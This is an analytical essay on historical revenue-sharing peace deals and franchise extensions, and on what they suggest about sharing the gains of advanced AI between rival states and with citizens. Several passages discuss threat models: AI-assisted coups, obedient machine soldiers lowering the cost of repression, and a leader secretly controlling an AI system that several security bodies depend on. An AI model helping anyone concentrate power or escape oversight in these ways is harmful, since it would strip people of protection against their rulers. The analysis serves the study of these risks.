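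## What peace settlements and resource revenue deals show

Governments and rebels have often divided the income from oil, gas and diamonds, though rival powers have never divided the income from advanced AI. Resource income is large and comes from a few places, so whoever controls the state can usually collect most of it. After a deal, one side has to trust the other to keep paying, even though the two may have fought for decades. Bell (2018), writing on economic power sharing in peace agreements, says negotiators have to persuade the parties that they will gain enough from new arrangements to give up wealth they control for one group alone. A country leading in AI would face a similar decision.

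### Whether sharing has kept the peace

*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) examines the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and four kinds of power sharing in their settlements. Political sharing gives each side seats or offices, territorial sharing gives a region its own government, and military sharing usually brings rebels into the national army. Economic sharing redistributes income or control over natural resources. The more of these an agreement included, the more likely peace was to last. A share of oil revenue on its own is closer to benefit sharing than to power sharing, unless it is large enough to pay for an army.

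Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, explains why combining different kinds of power sharing might work better. Money can help a minority party compete for the offices that political power sharing opens to it. Additional promises also protect a group if the other side breaks one. The parties fully carried out military power sharing in only eight of 16 agreements that included it between 1980 and 1996. Leaders also show that they are serious when they give up hope of victory and anger their own hardliners by doing so.

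A larger study did not confirm the result. *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)* (Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020) collects 286 agreements from 1989 to 2016 and uses the same statistical method to estimate the risk of renewed conflict within five years. Agreements with more kinds of power sharing had a somewhat lower risk, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Economic power sharing was associated with an estimated 63 percent lower risk, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from almost eliminating the risk to multiplying it by nearly five.

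The clearest effect came from giving the rival groups seats on commissions, such as the one that oversaw Burundi's ceasefire. Agreements that did this had about 72 percent less risk of renewed conflict. Fontana and colleagues suggest that commissions often start work early and can take the blame for unpopular decisions. The researchers tested many provisions, so this one might have stood out by chance, but the result is mildly encouraging for proposals to have rivals inspect AI jointly.

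Who sits on a commission matters too. Sierra Leone's 1999 peace agreement put the rebel leader Foday Sankoh in charge of a commission overseeing the country's gold and diamonds, even though his soldiers had terrorised civilians. According to Hoddie, Sankoh obstructed the agreement, and the peace process largely stalled until United Nations forces arrested him in 2000.

The most direct evidence about revenue is discouraging. Binningsbø and Rustad (2012), in *Sharing the Wealth*, examined specific policies for managing natural resources and covered more postwar periods than earlier studies. Countries were more likely to share wealth after wars over resources, but they did not find that sharing brought lasting peace after those wars. Binningsbø and Rustad suggest that other factors may matter more, or that governments designed and carried out the policies badly. In her doctoral thesis, Rustad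 (2012) adds that a deal may address the wrong grievance. A region angry about pollution or police violence, for instance, may not be satisfied with a larger budget.

### Which conflicts get an agreement

These comparisons could mislead because governments and rebels don't sign agreements at random. Rustad found that peace was less durable after resource conflicts, which are also the conflicts most likely to lead to wealth sharing. Sharing could therefore help keep the peace even if the comparisons show no benefit. It could also look more effective than it is, if exhausted enemies sign a deal because they have already decided to stop fighting.

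Mueller and Rauh (2023), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, tried to correct for this. Their data cover more than 440 power-sharing agreements between 1989 and 2020, including 73 comprehensive ones meant to settle the main issues of a conflict. They compared the months around an agreement with other periods that had a similar predicted risk of violence, using a forecasting system trained on past violence and about five million news articles. A year after a comprehensive agreement, violence was 20 percentage points less likely and 60 percent less intense than expected from the comparison periods.

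Mueller and Rauh's 2022 version, which mainly compared each country with itself before and after an agreement, found much smaller falls of about 10 percent in occurrence and 30 percent in intensity. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. A leader's private decision to stop fighting may also not appear in news reports, so exhaustion could still explain some of the improvement. And since every comprehensive agreement also dealt with the security forces, and most with human rights and the courts, the study can't isolate the effect of sharing revenue.

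An agreement can also end one war without preventing others. *Peace for our time* points out that power sharing often stops large-scale fighting between the government and the rebels who signed, but that new rebellions followed such deals in Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Philippines and Tajikistan.

### How a small share can pay for a war

The size of the share may explain some of the mixed results. In *Sharing oil rents and political violence*, Cordella and Onder (2016) conclude from a theoretical model that giving an opposition group a large share of oil wealth can prevent a conflict, while a small share can start one. They explain in Brookings' *Cash for peace?* that sharing reduces what the group could gain by fighting but also gives it money to fund a conflict.

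Suppose a government has oil income of 100, and a group could fight for it at a cost of 20, with a 40 percent chance of winning. With no income, the group can't afford a war. If the government gives the group 30, it can afford one. It would gain 28 on average (40 percent of the remaining 70), which is more than the war costs, so it fights. If the government gives it 60, a war would gain it only 16 on average (40 percent of the remaining 40), so it stays at peace. Any share between 20 and 50 leads to war. If losing also cost the group whatever was left of its share, that range would narrow to between 20 and 32.

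On this reasoning, a government should not begin with a small share and raise it gradually. Cordella and Onder also favour paying citizens directly, because an armed group then has to tax them to get the money. If the group in the example could collect only a quarter of what people received, citizens would have to receive 80 before the group could afford a war, and by then too little would be left to fight over. But people may need public services more than cash, and local governments are better placed to provide them.

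According to Brookings, a 1991 reform in Colombia sent more revenue to local governments, which made it easier for guerrillas and paramilitaries to seize the money and fund their operations. A transfer that prevents war may not last, since Cordella and Onder find that only some of the transfers worth promising in advance are still worth paying later. Some of those keep the peace by strengthening a repressive government.

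### Sudan's disputed accounts

Sudan's government and the southern rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed a peace agreement in January 2005, ending a 22-year war in which at least 1.5 million people died. The Financial Express' *Lack of full oil data threatens Sudan peace* (2009) calls the equal sharing of oil revenue the cornerstone of the deal. The states that produced southern oil received at least 2 percent of the revenue from it, and a new southern government and the national government in Khartoum split the rest equally. The south also kept its own army and gained the right to vote on independence six years later.

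Khartoum sold the oil and calculated what it owed the southern government. According to *Fuelling Mistrust* (2009), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, the southern government could not verify the published figures. Global Witness compared them with figures from the China National Petroleum Corporation, the main company operating the fields. The Mail & Guardian reports that the two sets of figures for 2007 differed by 9 percent in one group of oil blocks and 14 percent in another, and that the gap for 2005 was 26 percent.

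The government's figures were lower. Global Witness' *Oil production figures underpinning Sudan’s peace agreement don’t add up* points out that the two sets roughly matched in the only block that lay entirely in the north, where Khartoum did not have to share the revenue. Ordinary differences in measurement would probably have appeared there too, though the pattern does not prove that Khartoum was cheating.

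The two governments promised an audit, but it had not taken place by March 2010, when Global Witness (2010) reported a gap of 12 million barrels for the previous year in Upper Nile State alone. If CNPC's figure was right, the south was missing its share, nearly half, of the revenue from those barrels. Mistrust over revenue had already helped cause the south to withdraw temporarily from the national government in 2007, according to *Crude Calculations*.

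Despite these disputes, the south received billions of dollars, the two armies avoided a return to full-scale war, and the referendum took place in January 2011. Almost 99 percent of voters chose independence. The revenue formula expired when South Sudan became a separate country that July, taking about three quarters of the oil with it. Sudan still had the pipelines and the port, and it asked for about $36 a barrel to carry the oil, while South Sudan offered around $1.

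Sudan then began seizing oil in place of the fees it said it was owed. In January 2012 South Sudan shut down all its oil production, although oil supplied about 98 percent of its government's revenue. The two countries fought along the border that April. In September they agreed on fees of roughly $10 a barrel and about $3 billion in additional payments to Sudan, and production restarted in 2013.

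Sudan and South Sudan still had a ruinous dispute, but both had a strong reason to end it because each could cut off the other's oil income. The oil money also did little to hold South Sudan together. In December 2013, civil war broke out between southern leaders who had once fought on the same side.

### Aceh's disarmed rebels

Aceh, a gas-rich province at the northern tip of Sumatra, is a more hopeful example. The Free Aceh Movement had fought for independence from Indonesia since 1976, in a conflict that killed an estimated 15,000 people. In August 2005 the two sides signed a peace agreement in Helsinki that let Aceh keep 70 percent of the revenue from its oil, gas and other natural resources.

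The transfer of revenue to Aceh may have been necessary for the 2005 settlement, and Brookings calls it instrumental, but it was clearly not enough by itself. Indonesia had already granted the province 70 percent of its oil and gas revenue in a 2001 law, initially for eight years, and the war had continued. The rebels had not agreed to that law and had little reason to trust it.

The Helsinki agreement added self-government, an amnesty, land or other support for former fighters, and the right to form local political parties, which Indonesian law had not allowed. The rebels gave up 840 weapons in four stages between September and December 2005, and the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police at the same pace. Monitors from the European Union and five Southeast Asian countries checked each stage. Indonesia also agreed to let outside auditors verify how it divided the revenue.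 In December 2006 voters elected a former rebel as governor.

The peace has lasted, although the human rights court promised in the agreement had still not opened two decades later. Former commanders also gained more from the peace than many ordinary fighters and victims did. Aceh's gas ran down, and its last cargo of liquefied gas left in 2014. By then most of the extra money came from a special fund in the national budget, which a 2006 law had scheduled to end in 2027. The revenue share helped the two sides reach a deal, but self-government has probably done more to keep it going.

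Other circumstances helped too. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed about 170,000 people in Aceh, brought in foreign aid and gave both sides a reason to stop fighting. Indonesia also had a new president who wanted a settlement. Aceh is good evidence that a weaker side can give up its weapons and still receive most of what it was promised, but because these circumstances helped, it can't show how often the same terms would work elsewhere.

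### Paying fighters in the Niger Delta

Nigeria's 1999 constitution gives oil-producing states at least 13 percent of the country's oil revenue. State governments in the Niger Delta became rich by Nigerian standards, but many people living among oil spills saw little of the money. From 2006, militants blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, and by 2009 they had cut the country's output by roughly a third.

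That year President Umaru Yar'Adua offered them an amnesty. Fighters who gave up their weapons received a pardon, training and 65,000 naira a month, then worth about $400. The programme eventually enrolled about 30,000 people. Some former commanders received much more, through contracts to protect the pipelines their men had attacked. Unlike disarmament in Aceh, the payments had no outside monitors, and officials relied heavily on commanders to say who their fighters were.

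Attacks fell sharply and oil output recovered, but the calm depended on continued payments. After the government cut the amnesty budget and let the pipeline contracts lapse, a new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, began bombing oil facilities in early 2016. Output soon fell to its lowest level in more than two decades, and the government restored the funding. In 2022 the state oil company gave a large security contract to a firm linked to one of the former commanders. The payments secured several years of oil production, but people in the region also learned from them that attacking pipelines could be profitable.

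Research on Nigeria as a whole suggests that who controls the money within the receiving region also matters. Fetzer and Kyburz's *Cohesive Institutions and Political Violence* examines local governments, which receive about 20 percent of the revenue under a fixed formula. The amounts rise and fall with the world oil price, so local violence has little effect on them. When revenue rose, political violence increased where the state governor had appointed the local government, but the link was much weaker where voters had elected it.

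*How Can Countries Escape the Natural Resource Curse?*, the Center for Global Development's summary of the study, explains that governors tended to appoint people from their own ethnic group. Elections gave other groups a say in how to spend the money, so they had less reason to fight for it. If one faction controlled a receiving country's share of AI's gains, similar conflict could break out there.

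### Alaska's payments to citizens

Alaska shares oil money directly with its residents, though not as part of a peace settlement. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil and other mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay nearly every resident the same yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The amount is public, so residents can easily check whether they got the same as everyone else.

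Alaska's dividend is the kind of payment Cordella and Onder prefer, but the state has no rebels, so it can't show whether such payments prevent conflict. The payments can also be cut, as when Governor Bill Walker reduced the dividend by about half in 2016, to $1,022, after oil prices fell. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protects the fund but not the dividend, which legislators must approve each year like other spending. They have usually paid less than the old formula would have required. Unlike Alaskans, a foreign country receiving a share of AI's gains couldn't vote out politicians who cut its payments.

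### How AI differs from oil

Sudan's two governments could not agree on oil figures, even though an oil field cannot be moved abroad and meters can measure the flow through a pipeline. AI income would be much harder to measure, because a company can run the same model in another country or take its profits in another business. For example, if a company sold model access worth 100 to its own drug-making subsidiary for 10, a rival entitled to half of its AI revenue would receive 5 instead of 50.

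A share of national income or total tax revenue would be harder to evade, but it would include money unrelated to AI. Inspectors could also work out how much computing a country did by counting chips and reading electricity meters at data centres, but they could not work out how much the country earned from it that way.

The recipients also differ, in that a poor rebel group may need a share of the oil money before it can fight, while China's government can already pay for its own AI programme. Small transfers of cash are therefore less dangerous than small transfers of things China lacks, such as the most advanced chips. This makes it risky to exchange concessions in small steps if the United States supplies a few chips at a time, because an early batch might be enough to help China race while leaving it with much to gain from racing. It would be safer to begin with money or access to models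 and leave chips until later.

Access to models that run in the giver's data centres also has the advantage of being harder to seize than chips or model weights, much as an offshore oil field is far harder for rebels to tap or seize than an onshore one. In *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, Tesei, Andersen and Nordvik used data on 132 countries from 1962 to 2009 and found that oil windfalls made conflict worse where the oil was onshore but calmed it where the oil was offshore. They attribute the difference to how the oil's location affects each side's capacity to fight.

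The biggest difference between these settlements and a deal to share the gains of AI is in what the recipients could do if payments stopped. South Sudan had an army and controlled the oil wells, and militants in the Niger Delta could attack pipelines with little effort. Even Aceh's former rebels might have returned to the forests to fight, and Indonesia knew how damaging another war would be. A country that won the race to superintelligence might be able to disarm its rival or make itself safe from attack, and none of these settlements shows that it would then keep paying.

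Aceh is the closest case, because the weaker side gave up its weapons. But Aceh's share of the revenue was small compared with Indonesia's economy, and foreign monitors whose opinion mattered to Indonesia were present during the riskiest months. A rival's share of AI's gains could be far larger, and no outside power could put comparable pressure on the United States or China. The revenue promise also cost Indonesia less each year as Aceh's gas ran out. If AI income keeps growing, a fixed percentage will cost the winner more each year, so payments in the early years would be weaker evidence that the winner will keep paying.

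## Whether those in control keep sharing once they need no one

A winner that no longer fears its rival may stop sharing with it, and leaders who no longer need their own people could stop sharing with them too. Most people have no army to enforce a promise. Yet in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, elites across Europe gave poorer people the vote, which let them tax the elites. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain these reforms as a way to make promises to share believable.

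### Why elites gave away votes as well as money

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor could overthrow the elite and take its property, but a revolution would destroy some of that property and is possible only in some years. In those years, the elite can tax itself and pay the poor not to revolt. But the poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed, so if chances to revolt are rare, they do better to revolt while they can. The elite can prevent this by giving the poor the vote, which lets them set taxes every year from then on.

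Suppose 80 percent of people are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the rich earn 300 each, so average income is 100. The government can tax at most 40 percent of income, because at higher rates people would switch to work it can't tax, and it divides the revenue equally among everyone. A poor person then has 70 in a year with the maximum tax and 50 in a year with no tax. A revolution would give each poor person 60 a year from then on and leave the rich with nothing. People value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's.

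If the poor have a 20 percent chance of being able to revolt in any later year, the most the elite can offer them without the vote is worth about 56 a year, which is too little to stop them from revolting. Such an offer is enough only if that chance is at least 44 percent. Below that, the elite has to give the poor the vote, which is worth 70 a year to them. Each rich person's income then falls from 300 to 220, which is still much better than losing everything in a revolt.

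So those in power give people the vote when the threat of unrest is occasional, but only payments when it is frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, created a welfare state in the nineteenth century without giving ordinary people real power. German workers could cause trouble often enough to make promises of future payments believable.

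### The parts of this bargain that AI could remove

The elite in this model has no way to put down a revolution. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) adds the option of repression, which always works but has a cost. The elite then prefers to extend the vote only if repression would cost more than everything it expects to lose under democracy. In the example, each rich person would lose 80 a year, worth 800 in total. If human soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, repression could cost the equivalent of 1,000, and the elite would offer the vote. If obedient machines cut the cost to 500, it would repress.

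AI could also end the elite's need for workers. Bostrom and colleagues imagine cheap machines replacing almost all human labour, except where customers want something made by a person. People could then no longer pressure their rulers by striking. A government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies would also have little reason to worry about whether ordinary people paid their taxes.

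Losing their jobs might at first make people more dangerous to the elite. Suppose the poor could earn only 10 instead of 50, while average income stayed at 100. Democracy would then give each of them 46, less than the 60 they could get from a revolution, so even democracy would not prevent one. If AI replaced workers well before soldiers and police, people would have both a strong reason to revolt and some ability to do it, whereas if it replaced soldiers first, people might lose that ability before they felt any need for it.

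People who expected to lose the power to demand political rights would have good reason to demand lasting ones while they still could. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can't take the vote back, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed political parties. AI might make excluding them easier too. In the first example, if the elite had more than about an 11 percent chance each year of cancelling the vote for good, the poor would do better to revolt immediately.

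### Whether elites shared because they feared revolution

Some politicians admitted they were acting out of fear. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major electoral reform in 1831, opposed universal suffrage and said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In Sweden, the upper classes accepted full democracy in 1918 after labour protests that they saw as the start of a revolution. Redistribution often followed these reforms. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, although the First World War must explain some of that increase.

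Aidt and Jensen tested the idea on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by counting revolutionary events in other countries, since these could encourage rebels and alarm elites at home. Each additional event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major reform. For a country with a 5 percent chance of reform in a given year, that would mean a chance of about 8 percent. They controlled for income, education, war and many other factors, and calculated that omitted factors would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the included ones to explain the whole result. This is fairly strong evidence, though revolutions also spread democratic ideas, and their effect is hard to separate from that of fear.

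*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) looks more closely at the British reform. The House of Commons had approved it by a single vote in March 1831, and the election that followed was in effect a referendum on it. Over the previous months, farm labourers had rioted across the English countryside. The paper maps 2,818 of these "Swing riots" and compares them with the results in 244 constituencies. Each additional riot within ten kilometres raised the share of seats won by reformers by about half a percentage point. By this estimate, the riots account for roughly five points of the reformers' rise from 43 to 57 percent. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect, and the riots' locations did not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before most of them.

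Researchers still dispute how much the riots mattered. Some of Aidt and Franck's other methods gave estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the reformers' entire gain. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that these estimates are a statistical artefact, and that the evidence does not show that the riots were decisive or that voters acted out of fear of revolution.

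The reform also did little for the rioters. It raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent by giving the vote to people with more property than they had, but farm labourers got nothing. An elite may need to satisfy only the people whose support would turn a riot into a revolution. If the leaders of an AI company or a government still depended on a few thousand engineers and officers, they might share the gains only with them.

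More recent transitions give the theory less support. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined every move to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two widely used datasets. In 36 of the 65 transitions in one dataset and 33 of the 57 in the other, they found that disadvantaged groups had threatened the rulers with demands for redistribution and that the rulers had given way because repression was becoming too costly. But these counts include ambiguous cases that Haggard and Kaufman decided in the theory's favor. In Niger, for instance, the protests came mainly from civil servants and students, and foreign donors were also pressing for change. Without the ambiguous cases, the share falls from over half to about 30 percent.

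Aleman and Yang, using global data from 1970 to 1999, also found that demands for redistribution were not enough to explain transitions, and that how far the opposition had mobilised people mattered most. This is not much comfort if AI makes mobilisation easier to detect and break up.

### Sharing without a threat from the poor

If fear of the poor explains only some transitions, elites must sometimes share power for other reasons. The vote for women is one example. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and David Lloyd George's house, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think the campaign could have started a revolution. They credit changing social values, and add that votes for women did not threaten the rich with much more redistribution. Goodwill may therefore be enough when the powerful give up little by sharing. If AI makes its owners enormously rich, a decent income for everyone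 else might be a small sacrifice, although a say in how they use AI probably would not be.

Ansell and Samuels argue instead, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, that newly rich groups demand political rights because they fear the state will take their wealth. As industry grows, its owners have more to lose and can more easily fund a rebellion, so the landed elite gives them a share of power. Democracy should then be more likely where incomes are unequal, often a sign of a growing middle class, and less likely where a few families own the land. Incomes were much more unequal in Britain in 1867 than in China in 1880, where nearly everyone was poor, and it was Britain that became democratic.

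Their data for 1850 to 1993 fit this prediction. Going from very low to very high income inequality made a transition four to six times as likely in a given year, while the same change in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely. Neither effect was statistically clear once they controlled for both fixed differences between countries and changes that affected all countries in the same year. The results are therefore suggestive, but they fit this prediction better than they fit the theory that elites fear the poor.

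If Ansell and Samuels are right, people need wealth before they can demand protection for it. The owners of new AI companies might insist on independent courts and limits on government power, and others could benefit from these. But the poor play no part in the basic model. In an extended version, the newly rich can rebel alongside the poor, which improves the chance of victory but leads to higher taxes afterwards. AI owners with machines to defend them would have less need for the poor as allies.

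Elites may also accept democracy because they expect to control it. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, argue that outgoing rulers often write the new constitution to protect themselves. In South Africa, the transition deal guaranteed the party of apartheid a place in government for the first five years of democracy, and a temporary clause protected soldiers, police and civil servants from being replaced. Two decades later, income inequality was higher than at the end of apartheid, and Black South Africans earned on average a sixth of what white South Africans did. Besides the constitution, slow growth, poor schools and corruption probably contributed to this inequality.

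Albertus and Menaldo trace protections for departing rulers back to 1800, including legal immunity, appointed legislators, favourable voting systems and rules that make the constitution hard to amend. These protections can persuade rulers to leave, much as promises of safety might keep a frightened faction from attempting a coup. But whoever writes the rules for sharing AI's gains may likewise write in lasting advantages for themselves. People negotiating with an AI company or a government that is still in charge should therefore consider how they could change the terms later, as well as how much they would receive.

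The most dangerous thing to leave with the old rulers is control over force. *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, by Fearon and Francois, uses the example of Myanmar, whose 2008 constitution kept three key ministries under the army and left the rest of the state to whichever party won parliament. The National League for Democracy won and could pass laws, but it couldn't enforce them in areas the army controlled. In February 2021, after the party won another election, the army took back the rest of the state.

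### Whether redistribution provokes coups

Democracy can also break down because it redistributes too much. In *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson point to many Latin American coups that aimed to reduce redistribution. The majority may want to prevent a coup by promising lower taxes, but the rich have as little reason to believe that promise as the poor had to believe the elite's.

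In the first example, a 40 percent tax costs each rich person 800 in total, so a successful coup is worthwhile if it costs less than that. A 20 percent tax would be just enough to keep the poor from revolting and would halve the gain from a coup to 400. If a coup cost 500, the lower tax would satisfy both sides, but only if the rich expected the majority to keep to it. A constitutional limit on taxes might help persuade them. If AI reduced the cost of a coup to 300, however, no tax rate would satisfy both sides.

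Elites trying to prevent redistribution have caused a minority of democratic breakdowns. They caused four of the 19 breakdowns between 1980 and 2000 in one of Haggard and Kaufman's datasets, and eight of 20 in the other. In three of the first dataset's cases, populist leaders who promised more redistribution overthrew elected governments. The remaining 12 had little to do with conflict between rich and poor, and often involved one part of the military turning on the government. Sharing AI's gains could therefore provoke some owners to seize power, but a government that shared nothing could also be overthrown.

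Soldiers' own pay and budgets may matter more. The economist Gabriel Leon found in *Loyalty for Sale?* (2014) that coups were more likely in countries that spent a smaller share of their income on the military. Military spending also rose more after successful coups than after failed ones, which suggests that soldiers seize power partly to get more money. This supports giving the armed forces a secure share, but paying them for their loyalty also teaches them that they can get more money by threatening a coup.

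Soldiers also have reason to doubt a government's promises. In a model by Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, a new democracy that inherits a strong army wants to shrink it as soon as it safely can. The army foresees this and may take power first. Officers who expected machines to replace them would be in a similar position, so the last years in which an army still needed people could be unusually dangerous. A pension might calm these officers if they believed that a government with robot soldiers would keep paying it.

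### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue can often neglect their people, because they don't need educated workers or a broad tax base. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere. If machines produce nearly all the income, spending on schools and health no longer pays for itself, and those in control may gradually end it without anyone planning a seizure of power.

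Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes its oil industry heavily for the public's benefit. This suggests that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still depends on its citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so we can't tell from its example whether those institutions would survive if it didn't.

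One critic of the essays thought they put far too much weight on weak, slow economic effects. The critic argued that if people lose control to other people, the cause is more likely to be AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying than a lack of economic power, and that the remedies for these may be quite different. The reply was that economic pressure acts faster when technology changes faster, and that leaders can foresee it and act early. Slow-building pressures can also take effect suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars led states to reorganise around industry. The critic answered that rapid change and crises would help people planning coups at least as much.

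The critic is probably right that a coup is the more urgent danger. A group with loyal military AI could seize a country in days, while a government might take decades to abandon its people. But keeping people economically necessary also helps protect against coups. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers began a general strike, many civil servants refused his orders, and he gave up within five days. If AI systems had been running the power stations and ministries, he would have needed only those systems to obey him. Few governments could keep people necessary for long, however, if machines were much cheaper.

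### What survives a change of heart

People could receive their share of AI's gains in several forms, and some would be much easier to cancel than others.

| Form of share | How those in control could end it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Stop paying | Angry voters |
| Shares in AI companies | Move the profits elsewhere, or confiscate the shares | Courts and other investors |
| The vote | Rig or cancel elections | Parties, officials and protesters |
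| Joint control over force | Defeat or bypass the other holders | The other holders' refusal to cooperate |

Grants are the least secure form of sharing, because leaders can end them just by deciding not to pay. Even Alaska's popular dividend was cut after oil prices fell. Property is somewhat safer, since confiscating it usually alarms other investors. Suppose leaders could gain 20 a year by taking the public's shares in an AI company, but private investors would then demand returns that cost the company an extra 25. The leaders would leave the shares alone. Once the company could pay for its own growth, it would no longer need those investors, and the leaders would lose this reason not to take the shares.

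Votes are better still, because they let people replace leaders who have changed their minds, and because people organise around them. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that areas of England and Wales that gained representation in 1832 sent more petitions to Parliament afterwards, partly because their civic groups became more active. Anyone trying to take the vote away later would have faced better-organised opponents. But petitions and protests work only on leaders who need cooperation or don't want to use violence.

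Divided control over force is the safeguard most likely to last if those in power change their minds about sharing, because it doesn't depend on anyone's good will. Suppose a leader who wanted to cancel an election needed three separate bodies to send in their security forces, and each had a 30 percent chance of agreeing. If they decided independently, the chance that all three would agree is under 3 percent. But if all three relied on the same AI system and the leader had secretly gained control of it, dividing control among them would give no protection. One of the bodies could also use its own forces to seize power, so elected institutions would have to oversee each of them.

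### Public stakes in AI companies

A public stake is attractive because it gives people a share of the profits without requiring a new decision every year. One example is the proposed Windfall Trust for everyone alive. Whether such a stake lasts would depend mainly on who controls it.

If the government owns the shares, a leader who takes over the government gets them too. A large state holding could even help a power grab by giving the head of government influence over the company that builds the army's AI. When the United States took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it avoided part of this problem by taking no board seat and agreeing to vote with the board on most matters. But those terms also give the public almost no say in what the company does.

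An independent trust could keep the shares away from both the government and the company's executives. It would not need to own a majority of the company. After OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26 percent but kept the right to appoint the board. A public trust with a similar right could object if executives tried to move the profits elsewhere or make the company's AI loyal to themselves. Its trustees would be powerful, so the public would need a way to remove them. A ruler with enough force could still ignore the trustees.

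Giving shares directly to citizens would create millions of owners with a reason to object to confiscation. The main danger is that people who need money will sell their shares. Russia gave nearly all its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, but many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled many of the largest companies. Banning sales would avoid this, but people would then depend on dividends, which a company can postpone for years while it invests in growth.

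AI companies currently need customers, skilled staff, electricity and permission to build data centres, so governments can still ask for a public stake, voting rights and independent trustees in return. All these arrangements would be much harder to obtain from a company that no longer had those needs.
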